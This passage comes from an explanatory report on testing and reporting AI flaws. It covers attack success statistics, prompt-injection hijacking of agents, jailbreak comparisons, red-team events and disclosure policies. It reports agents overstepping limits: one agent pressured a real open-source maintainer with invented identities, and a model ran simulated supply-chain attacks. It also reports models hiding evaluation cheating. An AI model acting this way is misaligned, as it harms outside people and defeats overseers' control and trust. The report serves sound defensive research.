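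To tell these situations apart, the tester has to repeat individual payloads, at some cost in precision. Suppose the tester tries 100 payloads ten times each. If each payload always works or never works, the nine repeats add nothing, and the 1,000 trials contain only as much information about the overall rate as 100. Statisticians express this as an effective number of trials:

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

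N is the total number of trials, m is the number of repeats per payload, and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same payload, from 0 for independent results to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, the 1,000 trials give only as much information as about 180 independent trials, so a Wilson interval calculated with n = 1,000 would be much too narrow.

Real attacks fall between the two extremes. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* showed this with AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools and a legitimate task, such as handling a user's mail. An attacker has placed instructions for a second, malicious task in the data the agent reads, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes that task. The agents ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results are more useful for studying test methods than for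 judging current models.

CAISI looked closely at five malicious tasks:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient;
- download and run a malicious script;
- send a two-factor authentication code to a stranger;
- send a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day;
- email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand.

The attacks' average success rate rose from 57 per cent with one attempt each to 80 per cent with 25 attempts.

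If every attempt had an independent 57 per cent chance of success, at least one of 25 attempts would succeed in almost every case. Only 80 per cent of cases had a success, which suggests that some attacks hardly ever worked. Both averages would fit a mixture in which a fifth of cases never succeed and the rest succeed 71 per cent of the time, though other mixtures would also fit. A case with even a 10 per cent chance per attempt would have only a 7 per cent chance of failing all 25, so most of the cases without a success probably had a much lower chance per attempt than 10 per cent.

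The average also hides differences in harm, because it gives the harmless email the same weight as the ransom demand. CAISI found that the malicious script had a high success rate and could lead to many further attacks, while file theft succeeded less often but would do far more damage than an unwanted email. A company deciding what to fix first would need the success rate for each of the five attacks.

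Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they changed only the sampling settings, including the temperature. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 replies to each request under each of 49 configurations. The average success rate of a single reply stayed near 20 per cent at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, while more of those that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance, which was often enough to produce at least one success in 49 replies.

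Two products with the same single-attempt rate can therefore offer very different protection against a persistent attacker. Reporting the success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts shows the difference, as long as the report also explains whether the attacker repeated the same text or varied it. Testers should also consider how many attempts a real attacker would get. A stranger can easily send an employee 100 emails, but the employee may notice, or a spam filter may block the sender after the third.

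### When the judge makes mistakes

Every trial needs a judge, which is the person, program or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. For flaw B, a program can check whether private mail arrived in a test inbox standing in for the stranger's, and it will seldom be wrong. It is harder to decide whether a long reply gives real help with a crime, and testers often use another language model to do it.

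The reliability of a judge has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that it recognises as successes, and specificity is the share of real failures that it recognises as failures. If the testers know both, they can correct the observed rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity labels 10 per cent of trials as successes. The correction gives (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.85, or about 6 per cent. In 1,000 trials, about 59 attacks would actually succeed, and the judge would correctly label 53 of them. It would also mislabel 47 of the 941 failures as successes. Nearly half of the 100 reported successes would be false because failures are so much more common than real successes.

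The correction is only as accurate as the estimates it uses, which usually come from comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of replies. The true rate is below 4 per cent if the specificity is 93 per cent, but 8 per cent if the specificity is 97 per cent. With the original figures, an observed rate of 3 per cent gives a negative corrected rate. This can happen by chance or because the judge is better than the testers thought, and either way the observed rate is too low to distinguish from false alarms. When a judge reports only a few successes, having people read them all is simpler and safer than using a formula.

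A judge's errors also distort comparisons between products, because it may misread one model's replies more often than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that an attack defeats exactly half the time, with a judge that is 80 per cent accurate on both. On average, the observed success rates would be 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second. This happens, for example, if the judge recognises 76 per cent of successes and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures on the first, but recognises 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a safe kind of reply peculiar to Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. To correct for this, testers need the judge's error rates for each model and each kind of attack.

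The model under test is a poor judge of its own behaviour. In July 2026 AISI reported that models that cheated in its evaluations did not reliably admit it when asked. They often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either, so a judge that relied on that reasoning would also miss cases.

### Comparing two rates

Two attack success rates can differ because the products differ, or because the tests used different attacks, goals, effort or ways of counting. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison. The quantities behind the two rates have to be comparable, and each test has to measure its quantity accurately. They compare breaking the first condition to judging a new medical treatment by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival, a flaw that adding more patients would not fix.

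Their main example compares two jailbreak methods. Generation Exploitation's developers reported that it succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests, while GCG, which appends a computer-generated string, succeeded on 31 per cent. Generation Exploitation varies the sampling settings, and it produced eight replies under each of 49 configurations, or 392 per request. A scoring model then picked the most promising reply for the judge. GCG produced only one reply per request. Over 392 attempts, even a request that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, so the comparison doesn't establish which method is better.

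This also casts doubt on the value of some elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had succeeded on 88 per cent with about 50 attempts, although a different judge scored those results. A new attack should at least have a higher success rate than repeating the unaltered request.

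Some of those 160 requests were barely harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's policy forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests meant to break rules on political activity clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that answered all ten helpfully would still get the worst possible safety score.

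The choice of attacks can affect the success rate more than anything else. When CAISI used existing attacks on its Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent in AgentDojo's simulated office, the strongest succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks against the same agent on a random selection of user tasks, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest of these succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Holding back tasks was good practice because it shows that the attack did not depend on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and chat environments. Comparing one vendor's 11 per cent from old attacks with another vendor's 81 per cent from new ones would therefore mostly show how the attackers differed.

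Public competitions make the attacker's effort still harder to control. In one that CAISI analysed with AISI and the security firm Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. They found at least one successful attack on every model, which is strong evidence that none was immune. The percentage of attempts that succeeded is harder to interpret because it depends partly on the skill of each model's attackers and what they did after a success. For example, reusing a successful text 50 times raises the rate without revealing a new attack.

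Effort also includes computing power. AISI tested how far models could get through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network and found that they continued to make progress as their token budgets grew, up to 100 million tokens, so a comparison at 10 million may not hold at 100 million. The number of runs also differed. Three models averaged 10 runs at every budget, while three others averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and 5 up to 100 million. AISI's chart shades the range from the lowest result to the highest. That range tends to widen as runs are added, so a model with five runs can look more consistent than one with ten because it had fewer chances to produce an unusual result.

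*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents a method, drawn from a study of 14 models, that is both adaptive and designed to isolate one variable. These aims partly conflict. If the attacker revises its text in response to each model, the models face different attacks, and the tester can hold constant only the procedure, such as the starting texts, the attacker and the number of revisions. The resulting rates would describe how each model did against that much effort from that attacker. With one fixed set of attacks, the model can be the only variable, but it may do well merely because its developer trained it on similar attacks.

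Ranking 14 models involves comparing 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally vulnerable, testing every pair at the usual 5 per cent significance level would show four or five differences by chance, on average. A claim about a particular pair is more convincing if the tester chose the pair before seeing the results or tests it again with new trials.

### Ten of 122 runs

The same statistics apply when a model exceeds its instructions without an attacker. In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, using seven models and two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of these runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

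No single model had the overall rate of 8 per cent (10 of 122 runs). AISI gives the number of runs for the two models involved, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that all of Sol's unsanctioned actions came from one run. The other nine runs with unsanctioned actions must therefore have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% interval, if runs were independent |
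|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 5–14% |

The pooled figure depends on how many runs each model got. If AISI had divided its runs equally among the seven models and each model's rate had stayed the same, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. If AISI had tested only Mythos 5, it would have been 21 per cent. Pooling makes sense only for questions about the particular mix of models tested, such as how often AISI's staff should expect trouble if they repeat the same programme of tests. AISI has published HiBayES, a statistical framework for data with this kind of structure, which uses hierarchical models to estimate the rates of separate groups together while allowing them to differ.

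The 21 per cent figure is less certain than its interval suggests, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. Some of the nine runs may have gone wrong only because an earlier one had, in which case the nine provide less information than nine independent failures would. The instructions also differed between runs. In some, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope, though some agents that had everything they needed also misbehaved.

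AISI made the test conditions unusually permissive by deliberately giving the agents live internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not explain what they could and could not do with the internet. The 21 per cent is therefore not an estimate of how often a customer's agent would do the same. The incident is much stronger as evidence that agents can act this way, because their actions reached real people.

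### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI followed up with a more controlled test, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI placed it in scenarios that resembled cyber evaluations, with the model's cyber classifiers turned off. A tool called Petri used language models to simulate everything outside the agent, so no real system was at risk.

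*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The strength of this comparison depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48, for instance, Astra would have succeeded 14 times and Sol 3 times, with confidence intervals of 18 to 43 per cent and 2 to 17 per cent. The difference between them would be unlikely to be due to chance, but its size would be uncertain.

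Using the same simulator for all three models makes the comparison fairer than any between separate tests, but their runs still differed. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while the other two models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Astra's 29.2 per cent therefore partly reflects how it responds to an ambiguous answer, and a simulator that replied "no" might have produced a lower figure.

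AISI also repeated the test with instructions that limited the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions are less likely to explain all of these attacks. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour. This could bias the rate in either direction, because a model may attack more freely if it thinks nothing is real or hold back if it suspects a safety test.

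OpenAI's testing ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra 0 per cent. With the results of AISI's cheating tests, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), that makes four published rates at which Sol exceeded its limits.

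| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test for the Astra launch | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% |
| AISI's cyber evaluations | Attempting an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the task's goal | 12.6% |
| AISI's simulated scenarios | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% |
| AISI's July exercise | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 2.9% |

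All four can be accurate. Completing a supply-chain attack takes many more steps than going beyond a target, so its rate should be lower. The reversal between Sol and Astra is more puzzling. One possible explanation is that Astra respects a boundary when the task states it clearly, but pursues its goal more persistently when the boundary is vague. Testing this would require running both models on both sets of tasks, with the same instructions about scope and the same definition of a violation.

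## What evidence should a report of each kind of flaw contain?

A vendor that receives a report of flaw A can verify it by requesting the same file. Rerunning the test for flaw B may show nothing, leaving the vendor with only the tester's account. That account must contain enough detail for someone else to judge it, including several things that a report of flaw A can leave out.

### The two evidence packages

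| Architectural flaw | Behavioural flaw | What the evidence rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Affected version | Model identifier and dates of the trials, with the system prompt and settings if known | A product that has changed since the test |
| Preconditions, such as accounts and permissions | Full transcripts and tool logs | A result that depends on something the tester left out |
| Minimal steps | Number of successes and trials | A lucky run |
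| Observed effect | The consequence actually reached | Invented output mistaken for a leak |
| Faulty component | Reworded variants and their results | A fix that stops only the example in the report |
| Usually unnecessary | A goal fixed before the trials | A goal chosen to suit the results |
| Usually unnecessary | All failed attempts | Selective reporting |
| Usually unnecessary | The judge and its error rate | Failures scored as successes, or the reverse |

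The last three rows are usually unnecessary for an architectural flaw because the vendor can repeat the steps. If the server sends the wrong person's file every time, it doesn't matter how many other addresses the tester tried first. Race conditions are an exception, and a report of one should also give the number of attempts.

A model's name is seldom enough to identify what the tester attacked. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families and versions, has modes such as extended thinking, and is available through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. The developers Longpre and colleagues consulted need these details to fix a flaw, but most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Providers also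 change products without renaming them, so a report should include the date of the test as well as the model's name.

Testers should write down the goal before the test because they could object to many things in a long transcript. Suppose an agent's run could go wrong in ten ways, each with an independent 1 per cent chance. About one run in ten will then go wrong in at least one way. A tester who decides afterwards which of the ten was the target can report a success rate about ten times too high.

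Failed attempts are the easiest evidence to leave out, but the vendor needs them, or at least an honest count of them. If an attack succeeds in 5 of 500 trials and the tester attaches only the 5 successful transcripts, the vendor can't distinguish it from an attack that worked five times out of five.

### Planted secrets and logs

A model's statement that it has done something doesn't prove that it did. The mail assistant may report that it has forwarded a message when the harness has received no request to send one. It may also produce a convincing password that exists nowhere in the company's systems. Selvi found that a model asked for its hidden instructions may similarly invent some.

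A planted secret helps show that an attack leaked real data rather than text the model made up. The tester puts a random string somewhere the attack should not be able to reach, such as a private message in a test mailbox, and then looks for it where the attacker would receive it. If the string is 16 random hexadecimal characters, a model's chance of guessing it in one try is about one in 18 billion billion. If the string turns up in the attacker's inbox, it almost certainly came from the private message.

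This works only if the string appears nowhere else in the model's context. If the hostile message mentions it, the result proves nothing. Using a new string for each trial prevents confusion with anything the assistant has retained from earlier runs, and putting a different string in each message shows which message leaked.

Where the string appears also matters. If it appears in a summary that only the employee sees, nothing has leaked, because the employee is entitled to read the private message. An exact search can also miss leaks, because the model might send a paraphrase that omits the string, or encode the string in a form the search doesn't recognise. A match is therefore very strong evidence of a leak, but finding no match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked.

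Logs from the harness and the mail server can show that the assistant's claim to have sent something is false. The harness can record which tool the model requested and the arguments it supplied, and the mail server can record whether it accepted the message and where it delivered it. Both logs come from ordinary software, so they don't depend on the model's description of events. The two can differ, since the harness may log a request to send mail that the server then rejects. For flaw B, the best evidence is the planted string in the outside inbox, because it shows that the whole chain worked.

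An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to edit a log stored there. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* tells testers to verify that an agent under attack cannot suppress or alter its logs. This test is worth doing before anyone relies on the logs as evidence.

Outside testers usually can't see a vendor's logs or plant a secret in its system prompt. They can record the time of each run and any session identifier the product displays, so that the vendor can find the matching log entries. If a tester believes an attack has extracted the system prompt, the vendor can quickly compare the text with the real one. The tester can only look for signs that the text is genuine, such as the same long passage appearing in several fresh sessions after differently worded requests. This isn't proof, because a model can generate the same plausible but false text more than once.

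### What testers now put in their reports

Commercial testers have started to say what they will give clients when an attack works only once. Bishop Fox's *You’re Pen Testing AI Wrong*, an undated article from a US security firm, acknowledges that some attacks "won't happen the same way twice" and does not treat this as a failure of testing. The firm provides full transcripts, the surrounding context, and advice on avoiding similar problems. One of the firm's sales brochures, *The Human Element of AI Security*, also promises "caveats where needed".

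This is better than a screenshot of one alarming reply, because the client can see what led up to it. But neither document mentions counting trials or reporting failures. A full transcript of a single success doesn't show whether the attack works on half of all attempts or one in a thousand.

Bishop Fox also says that its reports concentrate on why an attack worked. One of its consultants found a safety policy stating that children should not play with fire, and asked a model to rewrite it for adults, arguing that adults shouldn't have the same limits. The model wrote that adults should play with fire. Bishop Fox attributes this to models interpreting intent and trying to be helpful. This hypothesis is plausible, but one transcript can't confirm it. The consultant could have tested it by making the same request many times with and without the argument about adults.

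The brochure describes a more elaborate case, in which testers built up a friendly, professional conversation and gradually moved it towards politics. The model eventually produced a plan for a propaganda campaign to destabilise a Western democracy, including slogans and a budget for influencers. Bishop Fox credits the careful preparation. To judge whether the preparation helped, a reader would need to know how often the model produces such a plan when asked directly. Chouldechova and colleagues compared other jailbreaks with direct requests in this way.

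*How to Use the OWASP AI Testing Guide to Pentest AI Applications* (2026), from Astra, another testing firm, tells testers to design tests around statistical distributions instead of single requests. OWASP AI Exchange, one of OWASP's AI security projects, gives the most specific instructions. It asks for reproduction steps and the observed reproduction rate, and says that a single pass or fail is not enough for a model whose output varies. Testers should run each test several times on the model version, prompts, tools and permissions used in production, and send attacks through the product's own interface so that its filters have a chance to stop them.

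OWASP AI Exchange calls for pairing each attack in advance with a way to detect success, such as searching for a piece of sensitive data. When an attack is meant to trigger an action, it notes that checking for the action itself usually works better than scanning the model's output.

Several of its instructions help to separate the two kinds of flaw. To test a tool's permissions, the tester sends forged requests, as with flaw B's harness. To test a product that retrieves documents, the tester adds a hostile document by the normal route, confirms that the search finds it, and only then checks whether the model obeys it. If the tester skipped the search check, a harmless answer could mean either that the model resisted the attack or that it never received the document.

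If the search returns a document the user isn't allowed to see, the product fails the test even if the model doesn't use the document. The report should then describe an architectural flaw, regardless of what appears in the transcript.

OWASP AI Exchange also counts gaps in coverage as findings. A report on the mail assistant should therefore state, for example, that the testers tried only English messages or never tested attachments. The Exchange warns against dismissing severe outcomes because testers rarely observed them.

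The *OWASP AI Testing Guide* is a separate project that OWASP still classes as an incubator project. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, dates version 1.0 to November 2025. The OWASP repository contains 32 tests: 14 for applications, 7 for models, 6 for infrastructure and 5 for data. The application tests include indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, and matters outside ordinary security, such as biased content and over-reliance on AI.

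These groups do not correspond to architectural and behavioural flaws, because a leak of sensitive data could be either. The guide may help reports most by numbering its tests. A tester can list which of the 32 tests they ran and which they did not, making it easier to compare two firms' reports on the same product.

### Two hundred reports at DEF CON

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, where 495 people spent two days in August 2024 looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers tried out a stricter standard of evidence based on Cattell and colleagues' definition of a flaw, so participants had to show that the model departed from its documented intent and scope.

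The organisers helped by writing a model card with "intentionally lofty and unachievable claims". It presented OLMo as suitable for all common uses of a language model, and a second model, WildGuard, as a filter against harmful ones. A panel from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, judged each report by three criteria:

- significance, or whether the problem was important;
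- evidence, or whether the data supported the claim;
- consistency, or whether the behaviour contradicted the model card.

The participants submitted 200 reports, and the panel paid out $7,400 of a possible $10,000. The software recorded every prompt and reply during the event, so nobody could submit only the failures and hide the rest. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

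The panel sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaw was not significant enough. The most common reason for rejection was that the participant had produced a single example of a well-known kind of failure. McGregor and colleagues compare such an example to a proof of concept in ordinary security, but say it does not show that a probabilistic system has violated its documentation.

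Suppose a model card says that a filter catches 95 per cent of harmful requests. At that rate, some harmful requests should get through, so a single miss doesn't contradict the card. But if a tester finds that the filter misses 40 of 100 harmful requests phrased as, say, questions about a novel, the card's figure is wrong for that whole class of input, and the difference is too large to be chance.

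One participant's experience shows how hard this standard was to apply. A security engineer first submitted single prompts that got harmful replies, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced bounties of $50 for interesting single prompts and $500 for systematic failures. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks to collect the $50 bounties, so the panel stopped paying them for jailbreaks at the end of that day. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several discussions with the panel he produced more systematic demonstrations. He won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in total. McGregor and colleagues believe he would not have persisted without both the early $50 payments and the later, higher standard.

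The organisers recommend that vendors aim for evidence of systematic failures while still giving limited recognition to single examples. Their advice rests on their experience of one event, where they also gave participants a great deal of personal help, and nobody ran a comparison event without the small bounties.

The panel discovered only while processing the reports that its own product was configured in a way that made jailbreaks easier. WildGuard was supposed to stop harmful requests, but when it detected one, the software just sent the request back to OLMo with an added instruction to refuse. It could have returned a fixed refusal. Participants could not see this part of the system, so they reported the result as misbehaviour by a model, although part of the cause was a configuration that an engineer could change. A tester with good transcripts need not identify the faulty component,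 because the vendor may be able to do so from the evidence.

Scoring was a weak point. The interface gave participants no way to label each reply as safe or unsafe, so they had to explain their judgements in free text. Automatic scoring "proved more confusing than useful", and McGregor and colleagues consider manual labelling the most valuable feature the organisers could add. The panel also sometimes struggled to decide whether a reply was harmful, because that could depend on the user's purpose or local law and custom.

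A drawback of comparing behaviour with documentation is that the response to a report may change only the documentation. Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and that the model card could be read as supporting that use. The panel changed the card to exclude legal advice, which left the model itself unchanged. McGregor and colleagues still expect the edit to prevent harm among responsible users.

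The standard also fits flaw B poorly. A filter's documentation can allow for some misses, but no company would accept an assistant that forwards private mail to strangers 5 per cent of the time. A single verified leak shows that the product does not work as promised.

### A common form for AI flaws

A tester who finds that one attack works on several companies' models may have to describe it several times, because each recipient asks for different information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting schemes. Five of them, alongside the form that Longpre and colleagues designed, show how much the demands vary:

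| Form | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 |
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 |
| Google's AI programme | 8–9 | 10–12 |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 |

Only three of the 12 schemes allow anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already made the flaw public or plans to, information that recipients consider important when deciding what to handle first.

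FLARE-AI is open-source software that produces one report for many recipients. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, it accepts reports of every kind of flaw, including failures that involve no attacker. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already occurred, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the software stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

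A reporter's other answers determine which further questions appear. The required information includes the affected system, a description of the flaw and the type of impact. Reporters can add steps to reproduce the flaw, files, statistical results and session identifiers that help a vendor find the relevant logs. They can then download the report or send it to developers, coordinators and incident databases.

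The form suits flaw A better than flaw B in one respect. The survey behind it looked for "instructions for reliably replicating the issue", and a behavioural flaw may have none. A reporter could enter the number of successes and trials in the optional statistical field, but can also leave it blank and rate the flaw's prevalence in words. In the sample report that Longpre and colleagues provide, the prevalence is "uncommon", which for flaw B could mean a success rate of 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

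The sample also shows that structured fields don't guarantee clear evidence. It describes an attack that extracted part of the weights of OpenAI's models. The system field lists GPT-3.5-Turbo, but according to the description, the weights came from two other models, ada and babbage. A vendor would have to ask the reporter which models the finding covers.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Some were security researchers who used early versions of the form to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms, the lack of an "unknown" option and nowhere to explain an uploaded file, and the designers fixed these problems. This is evidence that the form became easier to use. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. Several organisations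 that helped with the design have committed to connecting their systems to it, but this is weaker evidence of adoption than a count of reports sent and acted on.

### Two model reports

Both reports below concern the imaginary mail assistant, and every detail and figure in them is invented.

Report A: any signed-in user can download another user's attachments

- Version: mail assistant 4.2.1, tested on 3 September 2026.
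- Preconditions: two ordinary staff accounts. Attachment addresses end in consecutive numbers, so an attacker can guess them.
- Steps: (1) Sign in to the first account and save a message with an attached test file. (2) Note the address of the attachment. (3) Sign in to the second account and request that address.
- Effect: the server returned the file, including a random string planted in it, on three requests out of three. It refused the same request from a browser that was not signed in.
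- Faulty component: probably the code that serves attachments, which appears to check that the requester has signed in but not that the requester owns the file.
- Not tested: files shared through the calendar.

Report B: a message from outside can make the assistant forward private mail

- Product: mail assistant 4.2.1 in its normal configuration, tested on 3 and 4 September 2026. The settings page gives the model as "Standard, August 2026". System prompt and temperature unknown.
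- Goal, fixed before the trials: a random string planted in a private message reaches an outside inbox without the employee's approval.
- Set-up: a test mailbox of 40 messages, one of which came from outside and contained instructions to forward private mail. The employee asked for a summary of the morning's messages. Each trial used a new string and a fresh session.
- Result: 14 successes in 100 trials, a number chosen in advance (14 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 9 to 22 per cent).
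- Comparison: no leaks in 20 trials without the hostile message.
- Judge: a program that searched the outside inbox for the string. The tester also read everything that arrived and found two paraphrases of the private message, which the program had missed. Counting them would raise the rate to 16 per cent.
- Tool log: the assistant's activity list shows a search for private mail in 31 trials and a request to send it in 16. In three other trials, the reply stated that mail had been forwarded, but the list shows no request and nothing arrived. These count as failures.
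- Variants: ten rewordings with ten trials each produced 11 successes in 100. Six of the ten worked at least once.
- Earlier attempts: 35 runs with unfinished versions of the message, two of them successful. The main result excludes them.
- Consequence reached: test data arrived in an inbox that the tester controls. No real mail left the company.
- Attached: transcripts, times and session identifiers for all 255 runs.

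The vendor can confirm report A in a few minutes. Report B contains useful evidence beyond the 14 per cent figure. The variants suggest that blocking one phrase won't be enough, and the three false claims show that the tester was right not to rely on the replies. The vendor can use the report's session identifiers to check the tester's counts against its own records. It can also test the harness with a forged request, which the outside tester could not do.

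### The cost to outside researchers

Report B took 255 runs. At two minutes each, the runs would take a person working by hand eight and a half hours, with no promise of payment. The vendor might also suspend that person's account for repeated attacks. If vendors refused to read anything less complete, they would hear mainly from well-funded firms and from researchers they had already given special access.

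Evidence from both projects supports this worry. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that long forms with many required fields would discourage reports. At DEF CON, the organisers offered a programming interface for submitting evidence, but most of the accepted reports came through a simpler web page that required less work from participants. McGregor and colleagues add that participants lacked automated tools to search for attacks, which would have helped them show that a failure was systematic. The $7,400 in bounties averaged about $15 per participant.

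Vendors also have a legitimate complaint. McGregor and colleagues compared reviewing each of the 200 reports to a small peer review. A flood of jailbreaks followed the $50 bounty because weak evidence was enough to earn easy money.

The vendor can do much of the work in report B more easily than the tester. It knows the exact model version and system prompt, has the server logs, and can run 100 trials automatically without risking account suspension. A vendor can reasonably expect an outside researcher to supply the hostile message, the goal, the time of each run, the transcripts and an honest count of attempts. Recording failures adds little work if the researcher saves each run as it happens.

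Suppose a researcher reports one verified leak in four attempts. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the leak rate is wide, from about 5 to 70 per cent, but a vendor that knows the leak is real can measure the rate itself.

Money and form design don't remove the legal risk to testers. McGregor et al. and Longpre et al. both call for safe harbour, meaning protection from legal action for people who test systems in good faith. Without it, a tester's careful log of 255 attacks could be used as evidence against them.

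Asking for the full package of evidence is fairer when a tester publishes a success rate or ranks one product above another. Readers usually can't inspect the server logs or rerun the trials, so they depend on the tester to include the failed ones.

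## Who accepts a behavioural finding as a vulnerability?

Report B contains an honest count, a goal fixed in advance and 255 transcripts, but the vendor may still reject it. Each vendor decides which problems it treats as vulnerabilities and which it pays for. It may set this out in a vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders what they can test and where to send the results. If the vendor also offers to pay for findings, it has a bug bounty programme.

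### What 264 vendors' policies cover

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, compared the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found the companies in product lists that Gartner, a market research firm, compiled for nine AI categories. They used bounty platforms, security contact files, search engines and the companies' websites to look for each policy.

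The researchers found no way to report a vulnerability to 96 of the 264 companies (36 per cent). Another 40 per cent ran a bug bounty, 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them, and the remaining 8 per cent gave only an email address or similar contact.

Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant parts of their policies into 422 passages. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement). One of them then labelled the rest.

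The policies named types of AI vulnerability 140 times. These are some of the most common, with the number of times a policy put each one in or out of scope:

| Type | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
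| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors agree more about results that break an established security rule, such as one customer reading another's data, than about techniques or kinds of output. The wording of a report could therefore affect whether a vendor accepts it. Flaw B could be reported as a prompt injection, which four policies exclude, or as a stranger's unauthorised access to an employee's mail, which none of the four excludes.

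These numbers are small, and they describe policies rather than decisions about actual reports. Piao and colleagues' finding that prompt injection is in scope 71 per cent of the time is based on 10 of 14 mentions. A company may accept reports of problems that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor's policy didn't mention AI, but the company had patched a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code.

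Some policies explained their exclusions. Eight vendors wanted more evidence of impact, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, four considered the risk low and two said they could not patch the problem. Only five objected that the behaviour was hard to reproduce, although this is the most obvious difference between flaw B and an ordinary software flaw.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three groups:

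- *Proactive* vendors (46, or 17 per cent) explain how to report AI vulnerabilities. Nine of them actively encourage such reports, 29 simply add AI to their existing lists, and eight send AI problems to a separate channel that pays nothing.
- *Silent* vendors (115, or 44 per cent) accept security reports but say nothing about AI.
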